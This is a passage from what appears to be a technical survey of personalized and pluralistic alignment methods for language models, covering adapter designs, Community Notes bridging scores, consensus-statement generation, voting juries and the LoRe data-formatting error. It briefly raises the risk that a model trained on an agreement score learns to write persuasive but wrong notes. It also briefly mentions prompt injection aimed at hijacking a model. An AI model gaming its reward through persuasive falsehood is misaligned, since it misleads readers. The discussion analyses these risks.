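A second experiment tested whether the same directions help different people. The researchers kept each user's adapter fixed and estimated how strengthening it along each of eight shared directions would change its error on a query. They compared these effects across queries using a rank correlation, where 1 means the directions fall in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

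| Agreement about which directions help | Film tagging | News categorization |
|---|---|---|
| Two queries from the same user | 0.145 | 0.400 |
| Queries from different users | 0.008 | 0.059 |

Different users agreed very little. Agreement within a user was higher but still modest, and some of it may come from one person's queries often covering similar subjects. After adjusting for the overall size of the effects, differences between a user's own queries accounted for 82.7% of the variation in film tagging and 61.3% in news categorization. A private adapter that makes the same change for every query cannot capture these differences.

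The researchers designed their own method, LINEUP, around these results. It learns a bank of 32 small adapters, called factors, from many users. For a new user, it uses a summary of their history to select 4 or 16 factors, depending on the task, and the current query to determine how to mix four of them. LINEUP then adjusts the hidden state using a code of eight numbers, which it estimates from the history and refines in ten training steps. These eight numbers are the only parameters fitted to a new user, compared with 4.19 million in OPPU.

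The eight numbers are not the whole personal part, however, because the user's history also selects the factors. Removing pieces of LINEUP shows how much each contributes to film tagging:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Task model without personalization | 47.0% |
| OPPU | 61.9% |
| Full LINEUP | 64.5% |
| LINEUP without the eight-number code | 63.4% |
| LINEUP without the code, choosing among random factors | 49.7% |

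Removing the code lowers performance by 1.1 points, and also replacing the selected factors with random ones lowers it by another 13.7. Most of the personalization comes from matching users to the right shared factors, so the policy would still be personalized if an auditor deleted the code.

LINEUP had the best average result on all 12 measures across six tasks. It also needs less storage, about 151 megabytes for 1,024 users compared with 8.6 gigabytes for OPPU. But the tasks were film tagging, news categorization, product rating, and writing headlines, scholarly titles and tweets, and none involved moral questions. Adapters for people with conflicting moral views might overlap less, or overlap just as much while pushing the model in opposite directions.

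### Contrasting two models as they write

If a developer has both a personalized and an unpersonalized policy, the difference between their predictions offers another way to isolate the personal part. CoPe, the method of Bu and colleagues, uses this difference while the policy writes. It gives each possible next word the score

log P_user(word) − α log P_base(word),

where P_user and P_base are the word's probabilities under the personalized and unpersonalized policies. Suppose the personalized policy continues "Your plan is" with "risky" 50% of the time and "reckless" 30% of the time, while the unpersonalized one gives them 60% and 10%. Choosing the most probable word would produce "risky" in both cases. With α = 1, CoPe compares the ratios 50/60 and 30/10 and chooses "reckless", because personalization raised its probability the most. A filter first removes words that the personalized policy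 considers much less likely than its top choice, since a very unlikely word could otherwise win on its ratio alone.

With α = 1, this score has the same form as the implied reward in DPO. On five writing tasks, CoPe's output matched users' own texts better than OPPU's did, with an average relative gain of 5.67% on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. This gain reflects both the contrast and extra training of the private adapters. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar contrast within one model. It identifies the attention heads (components that move information between words) that most affect personalized answers, then compares the model's predictions with and without them.

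What the contrast isolates depends on which policy counts as unpersonalized, and each design has a different default:

| Method | Part specific to the user | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | Offset to the learned identity | A policy close to ordinary DPO |
| OPPU | Private adapter | The task model |
| PerFit | Personal shift | The model with its collective shift |
| LatentPersonal | Code that scales an adapter | The pretrained model |
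| LINEUP | Eight-number code and selection of factors | No default if only the code is removed |

In film tagging, comparing OPPU with the original pretrained model would mainly reveal the knowledge needed for the task. Comparing it with the task model would remove most of that shared knowledge and give a better estimate of what is personal.

Even then, the difference may reflect more than taste. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) argues that the shift personalization causes in a model's hidden state generally overlaps with the direction that represents facts. Amplifying the difference could therefore change the policy's factual claims as well as its style. Personalization can also weaken a policy's safety behavior.

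### Merging separately trained policies

Developers can also train several policies separately and combine their weights. Two projects from 2023 established this approach. Rewarded Soups averaged models trained on different rewards, and Personalized Soups merged models trained for different preferences to suit a user's choices. If one adapter makes answers warmer and another makes them shorter, all users could share both adapters and vary only the proportions, with one user receiving 70% of the first and 30% of the second.

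Combining adapters resembles combining the reward functions in a reward basis, but the result is less predictable. Averaging two reward functions gives exactly the average of their scores, whereas averaging the weights of two adapters may not give behavior halfway between the two policies, because the model's output does not change in proportion to its weights.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, use merging to build one policy for everyone. They trained separate adapters for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, assigning each comparison to the quality on which the chosen answer had the largest advantage. Before training the adapters, they estimated how the model's parameters would need to change to improve each quality. The four sets of changes differed in sign on about 71% of the parameters examined.

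The qualities seem to have been partly compatible, even though their four sets of changes disagreed in sign on 71% of parameters. The sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, which means they pointed in broadly similar directions. If a disagreement means that the four signs were not all the same, four unrelated sets would disagree on 87.5% of parameters. The 71% figure doesn't directly measure disagreement between people, since each adapter represents a quality rather than a person or group.

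MAPES resolves the conflicts one parameter at a time. It keeps the largest 20% of each adapter's changes, then adds up the remaining changes to each parameter and takes the sign of the total. It averages only the changes with that sign, giving up to twice as much weight to those that best match the estimated improvement for their quality. If the changes kept for a parameter are +0.4, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.1, the total is positive, so MAPES averages +0.4 and +0.1, which gives +0.25 with equal weights. A common-ground rule would leave the parameter unchanged because the changes have different signs.

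After merging, the policy is trained again with DPO and a penalty for departing from the separate adapters' average predictions. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, MAPES averaged 49.0 across five benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for a simple average of the adapters and 42.3 for ordinary DPO. Kim and Lee found that ordinary DPO after the merge accounted for most of the performance regained after merging. The final policy is a stronger compromise between four chosen qualities, but it has no part that adapts to users who would balance them differently.

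### What always-active experts share

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models with shared experts. A router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many experts, while the shared experts process every token. These experts are shared across tokens rather than people, so this division does not necessarily match the one between shared values and individual preferences.

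*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes why the arrangement helps. Shared experts can learn patterns useful for every input, so the other experts only have to learn what remains. Grammar is a plausible example, because a model uses it both to defend a moral position and to attack one. Even a model trained entirely on one person's writing could have shared experts, although that writing would contain no evidence about what different people agree on.

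These experts can still be very important. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a model with 498 million parameters and 66 experts per layer, two of them always active. Removing an always-active expert hurt text prediction much more than removing one of the others typically did. In the early and middle layers, sending tokens to random experts did relatively little harm as long as the always-active ones remained. Because removing a shared expert would damage answers for every user, an auditor could easily mistake its importance for evidence of shared values.

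The same dominance could make a policy harder to personalize. In these experiments, random changes in routing affected a layer's output roughly a tenth as much when some experts were always active. If a developer tried to personalize such a policy by routing different users to different experts, the choice of expert might have little effect on the answers.

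## Which methods model agreement directly?

In most of the designs so far, the shared part contains whatever training leaves in it. Other methods define agreement, calculate it, and use the result to choose or write text. Their definitions differ, and several are closer to an average or a majority vote than to common ground.

### How Community Notes scores agreement

Contributors to Community Notes rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the system, which predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

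μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

The global term μ is the general level of ratings, and the rater term iᵤ is higher for people who rate most notes generously. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The note term iₙ is the support for the note that the other terms don't explain. The system learns all these numbers from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that, in practice, negative viewpoints correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters.

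For a single note, the model is a line on a graph, with each rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and their rating minus μ and iᵤ on the vertical axis. The best-fitting line has slope fₙ and height iₙ at viewpoint zero. X publishes the note if iₙ exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40. Selvam and colleagues use 0.17 for μ and 0.17 for the average rater term, so a note at the threshold would get a rating of about 0.74 from a neutral rater of average generosity.

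Suppose 90 raters with a viewpoint of −0.5 all call a note helpful, and ten raters at 0.5 all call it unhelpful. The average rating is 0.9, but the line falls from 0.66 at −0.5 to −0.34 at 0.5. Ignoring the penalties used in training, its height at a viewpoint of zero is 0.16, so X would not publish the note. If 80% of the raters on each side call another note helpful and the rest call it unhelpful, the line is flat at 0.46 and X would publish that note.

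*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model uses viewpoints to account for as much of the variation in ratings as it can, so a note needs broad appeal to get a high note term. This is why people read the note term as agreement. Few notes have broad appeal; of the 1.85 million notes that Selvam and colleagues examined, 7.9% had "helpful" status.

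A note can have broad appeal without appealing equally to both sides. A note also scores 0.46 if everyone on one side and 60% of the other side call it helpful. X separately requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, but a note can meet that condition even if most people on one side dislike it.

The model also represents only one dimension of disagreement, which usually corresponds to politics. If the 20% of raters who object to a note all belong to a religious minority spread evenly across left and right, the ratings still don't vary with politics, and the note still passes. Adding dimensions could capture this divide, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the system might then bridge differences in tone or humor instead of ideology.

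### Where is neutral?

Ratings alone cannot show which viewpoint should count as zero. If we subtract a constant c from every rater's viewpoint and add c × fₙ to every note term, the predictions stay the same:

(fᵤ − c) × fₙ + (iₙ + c × fₙ) = fᵤ × fₙ + iₙ.

On the graph, this moves the vertical axis sideways, so the unchanged line crosses it at a different height. If zero moved 0.1 to the right, a note with a slope of 0.5 and a score of 0.36 would score 0.41, enough for publication. The population term in Reward Basis Decomposition has a similar ambiguity.

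We can apply the same model to the 60/40 example by treating accuracy, bluntness and warmth as the notes and each group's weights as its ratings. If the groups' viewpoints are 2 units apart, the slopes are 0 for accuracy, 1 for bluntness and 0.5 for warmth.

| Viewpoint treated as zero | Viewpoints of the 60% and 40% groups | Agreement scores for accuracy, bluntness and warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Midway between the groups | 1, −1 | (2, 0, 0.5) |
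| Average person | 0.8, −1.2 | (2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| Larger group | 0, −2 | (2, 1, 1) |
| Smaller group | 2, 0 | (2, −1, 0) |

All four rows fit the groups' weights perfectly, even though bluntness scores 0 in the first row and 0.2 in the second. No choice of zero produces the common ground, (2, 0, 0), because bluntness scores 0 only at the midpoint, and warmth scores 0.5 there.

In practice, penalties in the training objective determine the zero point. The system minimizes the squared prediction errors plus penalties on the squares of the viewpoints and the other terms. The penalty on rater viewpoints is smallest when they average zero, which gives a bluntness score of 0.2. The penalty on note terms is smallest when the score is 0. If the two penalties have equal weight and everything else stays fixed, the score is 0.1. "Neutral" therefore depends partly on who rates notes, which coordinated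 groups can exploit, and partly on the penalty strengths the developers chose.

The penalties also pull the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero, as Li and Bakker point out. A low score can therefore result from a lack of ratings rather than disagreement among raters.

### Training a language model on the score

Li and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), which trains a language model to write notes that score well. A reward model would first learn to predict how different types of users would rate a note. The system would then combine these predicted ratings into an expected note term and use it as the reward for training the language model.

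They expect that a model trained only on this score would settle on a bland style that offends no one, so they suggest also rewarding notes that try new styles or approaches. A more serious risk is that the model learns to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. The score measures whether people with different viewpoints find a note helpful, and they could all miss the same error.

There does not seem to be a published case of anyone training a language model's weights on the Community Notes score. X's developer terms forbid outsiders to train models on note text, according to Selvam and colleagues, which may be one reason. Several related projects use parts of the idea:

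- Supernotes, which *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes, uses a language model to write several candidate notes. A second model predicts how a simulated jury of diverse raters would judge them, and the system picks the best. The ratings guide the selection but do not train the writer.
- X introduced Collaborative Notes in February 2026. Its language model, Grok, drafts a note, and contributors rate it and suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of these notes and found that feedback made them more helpful. Here the feedback goes into revising the note.
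- *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model with a method also called RLCF, but the community feedback consists of citations. Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, with no adjustment for the viewpoints of the people citing it.
- *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write consensus statements despite prompt injection, meaning text in the input that tries to hijack the model. One of its rewards is for matching the majority's position, which is a different definition of consensus.

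Li and Bakker tested how well a model can do without such training. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their system of prompted models posted 1,614 notes on X. Among people who had rated every note on the same post, its notes scored 0.21 on average, compared with 0.18 for human-written notes.

However, the improvement varied with raters' politics. In one statistical model, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only 0.01 higher. An agreement score can therefore rise almost entirely because of raters in the center and on one side, and a writer trained on the score could learn to raise it the same way.

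### Predicting who will agree with a statement

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in generating statements that a group can agree on. People in the UK, in groups of four or five, each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters generated 16 candidate consensus statements from these opinions. A reward model then used each person's opinion separately to predict how much that person would agree with each candidate.

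To choose a statement, the system combined the predictions with a formula from welfare economics. If u is one person's predicted agreement, the group's score is

[average of u^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α)).

α sets how much weight the least satisfied people get. When α is 0, the score is the mean agreement. As α approaches 1, the score approaches the geometric mean, which ranks statements in the same order as the product of everyone's agreement. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the lowest agreement in the group. Ranking by either the product or the lowest agreement can put a different statement first than ranking by the mean, as the earlier example of two statements showed.

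The main version used the mean. Participants preferred its statements to those of prompted models without the extra training more than 70% of the time. They also preferred their favorite of its statements to their favorite of the other participants' opinions 65% of the time, although those participants were not trying to find a consensus. In about half of the rounds, the group was initially divided on the question. In 40.8% of those rounds, everyone at least somewhat agreed with one of the model's statements.

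Bakker and colleagues tested whether the model achieved this by writing statements that almost anyone would like. They silently left one or two people's opinions out of the input. Those people agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less, on a seven-point scale, than the people whose opinions were included, but rated the statements' quality about as highly. The statements therefore reflected the opinions in the input, and a different selection of people from the same group could produce a different "consensus".

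Whether statements were chosen by the mean, the product or the lowest value made no reliable difference to the average or lowest agreement in a group. Bakker and colleagues note that the mean already improved agreement among the strongest dissenters. The test may also have put the lowest-value rule at a disadvantage, because the reward model learned from each person's comparisons between statements. These comparisons cannot show who is worst off, for the reason Shirali and colleagues gave for groups.

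Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned the statement-writing model on statements that people had rated as high quality, whether or not the raters agreed with them. They used predicted agreement only to choose among the model's statements, not to train it, so its weights don't have to represent consensus.

### A jury of personal reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) replaces the average with a vote. It gives each person positive or negative weights on a shared reward basis. When a user asks a question, the language model writes several answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

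Using only the order of the answers avoids the problem of comparing different people's scores, but it also discards how strongly each person feels.

Freedman tested the method on simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with weights on six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The weights came from assumptions about each period rather than historical data. The juries answered three questions, on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, using four voting rules:

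- Plurality counts first choices.
- Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes.
- Copeland's method picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests.
- Borda count gives an answer points for each answer ranked below it.

When all jurors came from the same century, the four rules produced the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they did so for only one of the three questions. On gender equality, plurality and instant runoff usually chose the answer that the 16th-century jury preferred, while Borda and Copeland usually chose the 20th-century jury's answer. This is probably because the 16th-century jurors ranked the answers similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, and supplied a large block of first-choice votes. The correlation among 20th-century jurors was only 0.08.

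A jury can also ignore a minority. In the 60/40 example, the larger group ranks the replies, from best to worst, as blunt, warm, plain, and the smaller group ranks them plain, warm, blunt. If the jury has the same split, the blunt reply wins under all four rules, even though the smaller group likes it least.

The method is "adaptive" because it updates the jury as people's values change. Developers keep the basis fixed, collect comparisons from new people and drop jurors recruited too long ago. Freedman proves that the difference between the jury's values and the current population's is at most the sum of the errors from misestimating jurors' weights, having a limited number of jurors, and using old ones. If values change by at most δ per round of recruitment and the jury includes the last ω rounds, the error from old jurors is at most (ω − 1)δ/2, or 4.5δ for ten rounds. Keeping fewer rounds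 reduces this error but leaves a smaller jury.

The bound covers only preferences that the original basis can express, since new jurors' weights cannot add a missing feature.

### Norms as shared constraints

Another approach, from research on social norms, treats norms as rules that apply to everyone and desires as rewards that belong to individuals. A person might return a tray in a cafeteria because they like tidiness or because people there are expected to return trays. Watching several people helps distinguish these explanations, because a norm would affect everyone there.

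Suppose 50% of diners would return their trays if there were no norm, 90% would if there were one, and we initially think a norm is as likely as not. Seeing one diner return a tray multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises its probability to 64%. After five diners in a row return their trays, the probability is 95%.

This calculation can identify a shared norm only with an assumption about what individuals would want to do if there were no norm. If 90% of diners like returning their trays anyway, seeing them do it is not evidence of a norm, because common desires can produce the same behavior.

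In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) tested whether people reason this way. They gave 200 Americans stories about returning trays and littering. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely after a character left one on the table, and more likely again after an observer asked the character to return it. Models that included both norms and desires matched participants' judgments well, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98.

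But participants did not treat norms and desires as independent. They thought people were more likely to want to return their trays if there was a norm of returning them. A model in which norms affect both desires and actions predicted best for littering, but the other models did better for trays. If people absorb norms into their own desires, a model cannot cleanly assign each preference to the shared part or the personal part.

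Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that learn norms by watching one another. Each agent maximizes its own reward minus the expected cost of breaking norms. For each possible norm, the cost of a violation is

(probability that the norm exists) × (what breaking it costs this agent).

All agents assume that the same norms apply to everyone, but each can have its own penalty for breaking them. Two agents could therefore share a norm and still differ in how much reward it would take for them to break it.

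The agents gathered apples beside a river they had to keep clean. In one test, a new agent watched three experienced agents follow five norms, such as cleaning the river when it became too dirty, and considered 68 possible norms. After 300 steps, it had learned 83% of these five norms with at least 95% confidence, but the experienced agents followed only 32% of the norms it had learned.

Some of the extra norms overlapped with real ones. For example, a rule that applies when the river is more than 30% dirty also applies when it is more than 40% dirty. Others came from coincidence: the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so no one ever moved around while it was very dirty, and the learner sometimes inferred that doing so was forbidden. The learner also gave the real norm of paying cleaners an average probability of only 0.4, because the experienced agents often had trouble reaching their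 cleaners and failed to pay them.

In another test, three agents started without established norms and gradually became confident in the same ones. Many of these norms had no useful function, and the agents had adopted them by copying one another's behavior. Agreement about a rule therefore did not show that it served anyone's interests.

### How the definitions compare

The methods can favor different replies in the 60/40 example. In the table, each group's scores for the plain, blunt and warm replies serve as its ratings or predicted agreement.

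| Method | What it counts as consensus | Reply chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Community Notes, zero midway between the groups | Cross-group agreement, with groups counted equally | Warm |
| Community Notes, zero at the average person | Population average | Warm |
| Bakker and colleagues, mean | Average within the group consulted | Warm |
| Bakker and colleagues, lowest value | Agreement of the least satisfied person | Plain |
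| Freedman | Winner of a vote on rankings | Blunt |
| Norm learning, with a norm of at least 0.9 accuracy | A rule that applies to everyone | Blunt for the 60% group, plain for the 40% group |

RLCF would use the same definition as Community Notes, so it would also depend on where zero is. The lowest-value rule is closest to common ground, but it applies to each reply as a whole rather than to each weight separately.

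Norm learning is the only method in the table that gives the two groups different replies. The accuracy norm rules out the warm reply for everyone, and each group then gets its favorite among the rest. The other methods choose one text for everyone, even when they begin by modeling each person separately.

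## Does the personal part predict anything the shared part misses?

A model with a personal part should predict people's choices better than the same model without it. If it doesn't, the split has captured nothing useful about individuals. Eldagla and colleagues ran this test on their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), and found that the personal part added nothing measurable. Earlier papers report sizable gains from personalization, but much of their evidence comes from simulated users, and a data error affects one prominent result.

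### Deleting the personal part

The test used two datasets in which real people compared chatbot answers and each comparison is linked to the person's ID. PRISM is the multinational collection of conversations used earlier to test P-RLHF, and Community Alignment is a study of 15,000 people in five countries. From Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 users who each had at least 50 usable English comparisons. The median for these 200 users was 225. They also used data from 1,029 PRISM users, but with only about a tenth as much data per person.

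A frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series turned each answer into 4,096 numbers, and RBD learned scoring directions over these numbers. The Community Alignment data was split by conversation turn, with 20% of turns used to choose settings and another 20% for the final test. Splitting by turn matters because one turn can produce several comparisons involving the same answer. If some were in the training data and others in the test data, a model could score well by memorizing which answer won.

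The Skywork model alone predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices in Community Alignment, and RBD predicted 3.0 percentage points more. When the researchers set every user's personal deviation to zero, leaving only the population direction, accuracy hardly changed. They estimated the personal part's contribution at −0.07 points, with a spread of 0.19 points across runs, so the entire gain came from the shared part. On PRISM, the population direction alone predicted 63.3% of choices, compared with 59.0% for the Skywork model.

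Fitting a personal part for new users did not help either. In this test, RBD learned its basis and population direction from 140 of the Community Alignment users, then fitted only a deviation for each of the other 60.

| Comparisons from each new user | Population direction alone | With a fitted personal part | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
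| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

With five or ten comparisons, the deviation mostly fits noise. The population direction beat the Skywork model by 2.9 points for these 60 people, although RBD was trained only on other users' choices. That direction predicted a new user's choices better than a model adjusted to the user's own answers.

### Could RBD have found personal tastes?

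These results could mean that the data contain no personal tastes, or that RBD can't find them. RBD's strong penalty on personal deviations might prevent it from finding them, so Eldagla and colleagues repeated the test with nine penalty strengths, from 16 down to 0. The personal part made no clear difference at any of them. With no penalty, it contributed −0.12 points, with a spread of 0.24. A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain the results either, since there was no gain among the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

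The researchers also created 60 simulated users whose tastes they knew. A language model wrote 1,200 answers that were high or low on one of ten traits, and each simulated user liked a few of the traits and disliked a few others. Each user made 240 comparisons, close to the median in Community Alignment, for a total of 14,400. All the users judged answers from the same pool. If each user had judged answers written for them, a single direction that detected those answers could have predicted everyone's choices without any personal part.

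| Scoring direction | Held-out accuracy for simulated users |
|---|---|
| Skywork model | 48.0% |
| One direction fitted to everyone | 52.2% |
| Each user's own fitted direction | 91.1% |
| Each user's true direction | 100% |

A further comparison tested each user's own direction against one fitted to another, randomly chosen user. A user's own direction might beat the Skywork model only because it captures what people in this dataset tend to like. Another user's direction has the same advantage, so the difference between the two measures what is specific to the individual. This difference averaged 40 points over four runs for the simulated users and was about zero for the real users in PRISM and Community Alignment.

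PRISM has so little data per person that RBD might fail there even if it worked elsewhere. To check, Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial taste in PRISM's pairs of answers. They chose a direction in the 4,096-number space, removed any existing preference along it, and made one group of users favor it and another oppose it. With 15 comparisons per user, RBD's accuracy rose from 53.9% without the planted taste to 82.7% with it. Each user's own direction reached 87.7%, and a single direction for everyone 57.3%. Planting a taste for confident or fluent answers gave similar results.

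### What the null result leaves open

The planted taste was very strong. It made the chosen and rejected answers differ along one direction by half the typical distance between two answers. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the difference along a random direction is usually about 1/64 of that distance, so the planted difference was about 32 times the usual size. The only other nonzero strength tested was eight times larger. RBD can therefore find a strong taste in PRISM, but the experiment doesn't show how weak a taste it could detect.

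The simulated users were also easier to model than real people. They always chose according to their tastes, the test left out pairs they were nearly indifferent about, and each taste was defined as a direction in the same 4,096 numbers that RBD used. Even so, about half the time, RBD's estimate of a user's taste was closer to some other user's true taste than to that user's own.

RBD could easily miss a weak taste in real data. Suppose people in general choose the blunter of two otherwise equal answers 50% of the time, and one user chooses it 55% of the time. After the validation and test data are set aside, the median user in Community Alignment has about 135 comparisons left for training. Even if the two answers in every comparison differed only in bluntness, the standard error on that user's share would be 4.3 percentage points, almost as large as the 5-point difference the model has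 to detect.

Held-out accuracy can also miss an improvement, because it only measures whether the model picks the right winner. Suppose the population direction gives an answer an 80% chance of winning, and the personal part correctly lowers it to 60%. The model now describes the user better, but its accuracy stays the same because it still predicts the same winner. A measure based on the predicted probabilities, such as the likelihood that RBD maximizes in training, would reflect the change.

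People's tastes may also take forms that RBD cannot represent well. Someone may prefer a moderate amount of something, or their preference may depend on the prompt, and PAL allows for both. A weighted sum can capture such tastes only if the frozen numbers already represent them suitably, and all of these tests used the same Skywork model. Eldagla and colleagues therefore describe their result as a limit on what RBD could recover with this model and data, and do not claim that individual preferences are absent.

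The small error ranges may also make the results look more precise than they are, since they reflect variation between runs on the same 200 people. A separate fit for these people reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 67% in the main test, so details of the training procedure may matter more than the random seed.

### The formatting error in LoRe

Results from LoRe, which gives each user a blend of shared basis functions, had seemed to show that personalization works very well on PRISM. Bose and colleagues used about four comparisons per person for fitting and reported 71.0% accuracy both for people whose data had helped train the basis and for people new to the model. Their pooled model learned a single scoring direction from everyone's comparisons.

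| Dataset | Users | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,286 real people | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training user | 40 real people | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training user | 40 real people | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 2,000 simulated users | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| PersonalLLM, most similar users | 2,000 simulated users | 93.2% | 96.0% |

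Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code formatted the chosen and rejected answers differently. It stored the chosen answer as ordinary text and the rejected one as a Python list, so the reward model received the rejected answer with the list's square brackets, quotation marks and commas. A model could therefore identify the chosen answer by looking for the one without brackets.

The held-out comparisons had the same flaw as the training comparisons, so testing on them gave about 98% accuracy and didn't reveal that the model had learned something useless. The error also made all of LoRe's basis functions converge on the same direction, the one that detected the formatting.

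The researchers corrected the code so that both answers had the same format. They also discarded 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because they had no rejected answer, and the code had represented the missing answer as an empty pair of brackets. Held-out accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model's.

They found a second mistake. LoRe's code includes an optional penalty meant to keep the basis close to the existing reward model's scoring direction. But the code loaded that model without its scoring layer and used a column of numbers from an unrelated internal layer instead. The penalty therefore pulled the basis toward a meaningless direction, and using the same column as a baseline would misstate how well the existing model performed.

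Eldagla and colleagues, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, say the formatting error affected the published accuracies. The corrected figure of 59% matches the Skywork model's accuracy on PRISM, which suggests that PRISM is the dataset involved. If so, the error casts doubt on LoRe's 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, its lead there over the pooled model and PAL (64.9%), and its apparent success with new users. It also weakens the LoRe paper's broader claim that the method keeps working with large numbers of real users.

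It is unclear how much the error changed the published numbers. One scoring direction is enough to detect brackets, so a pooled model trained on the flawed data should also have reached about 98%. Bose and colleagues reported only 62.5% for theirs, so the published results may have come from a different version of the code or the data.

Bose and colleagues prepare each dataset with a separate script, so the other datasets may be unaffected. If so, their Reddit results are the best remaining evidence for LoRe from real people. Each of these people had labeled thousands of summaries, and the new users each supplied 50 comparisons for fitting.

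With the errors corrected, LoRe scored 3.2 points below the Skywork model on Community Alignment. LoRe had largely memorized its training data, predicting 99.5% of the choices in it but only 61% of the held-out ones, compared with 72.5% and 67% for RBD. LoRe ran without a penalty in this test, as in the original paper, so the comparison is better evidence about the value of penalties than about the two ways of representing users.

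### Positive results from simulated users

The reward-feature model did well in tests by Barreto and colleagues, who simulated users to control how much they disagreed. They calculated 13 features of each answer, including its length, its number of adverbs and its number of synonyms for words in the prompt. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each feature and always chose the answer with the higher total. The model had to learn useful features from 60 of these users and then predict the choices of 500 new ones.

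With ten comparisons from each new user, the model predicted 70.5% of choices, compared with 62.6% for a pooled model that ignored who was choosing. Accuracy rose to 76.6% with 30 comparisons and 79.0% with 90. But it was only 58.9% with five comparisons and 54.8% with one, so the pooled model was more accurate for users who had supplied very little data. RBD's personal part also did worst with the fewest comparisons.

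In another test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as stand-ins for users. Each had learned from many people's preferences, so none represented an individual. They trained the reward-feature model on all but one of the stand-ins, then adapted it to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. The adapted model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. However, they had kept only pairs on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority. This concentrates the test on pairs where personalization can help, so it doesn't show how much difference personalization would make across ordinary conversations.

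PReF chooses informative questions for each new user. Shenfeld and colleagues tested it mainly on users simulated by a language model. GPT-4o simulated 84 people, each with two preferences, such as for concise and formal answers. They generated pairs of answers that differed in these traits and had all 84 simulated people judge the same 100 pairs. They also relabeled PRISM, using its participants' self-descriptions to simulate 50 people's judgments of each pair.

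On the relabeled PRISM data, PReF's replies beat unpersonalized ones 76.7% of the time after five answers from a new simulated user and 80.2% after ten. Replies that followed instructions written by the real participants won 61.9% of the time. A language model also judged these comparisons. PReF therefore learned preferences as simulated by a language model, and these may be stronger and more consistent than those of the people the model imitated.

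### A test with 28 volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers from Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer saw two replies to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned their weights from the first 15 choices. For the other 15 prompts, the volunteer compared an ordinary GPT-4o reply with a version of it revised to suit their weights.

Volunteers preferred the personalized reply 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. Some almost always preferred it, while others were nearly indifferent. This is encouraging given so little data per person, especially as PReF had learned its base functions entirely from simulated users.

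But the study doesn't show that the benefit came from personalization. If nearly everyone liked more engaging replies, for example, PReF could have learned this separately from each volunteer and won most of the comparisons without identifying any differences between them. People might also have preferred any revised reply to an unrevised one. Showing each volunteer some replies revised for another volunteer would have tested both possibilities, just as RBD's tests used another user's direction as a baseline.

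### What could reconcile the results?

Part of the conflict may come from what each experiment compared. The LoRe and reward-feature experiments compared a personalized model with a separately trained pooled model, which can differ in more than the personal part. On the Reddit data, increasing the number of comparisons per training user from 100 to 150 improved the pooled model by 3.7 points but LoRe by only 0.9, which halved LoRe's lead. Some of the original lead may therefore have come from a poorly trained pooled model. Eldagla and colleagues instead deleted the personal part of a single trained model, which better isolates that part's contribution.

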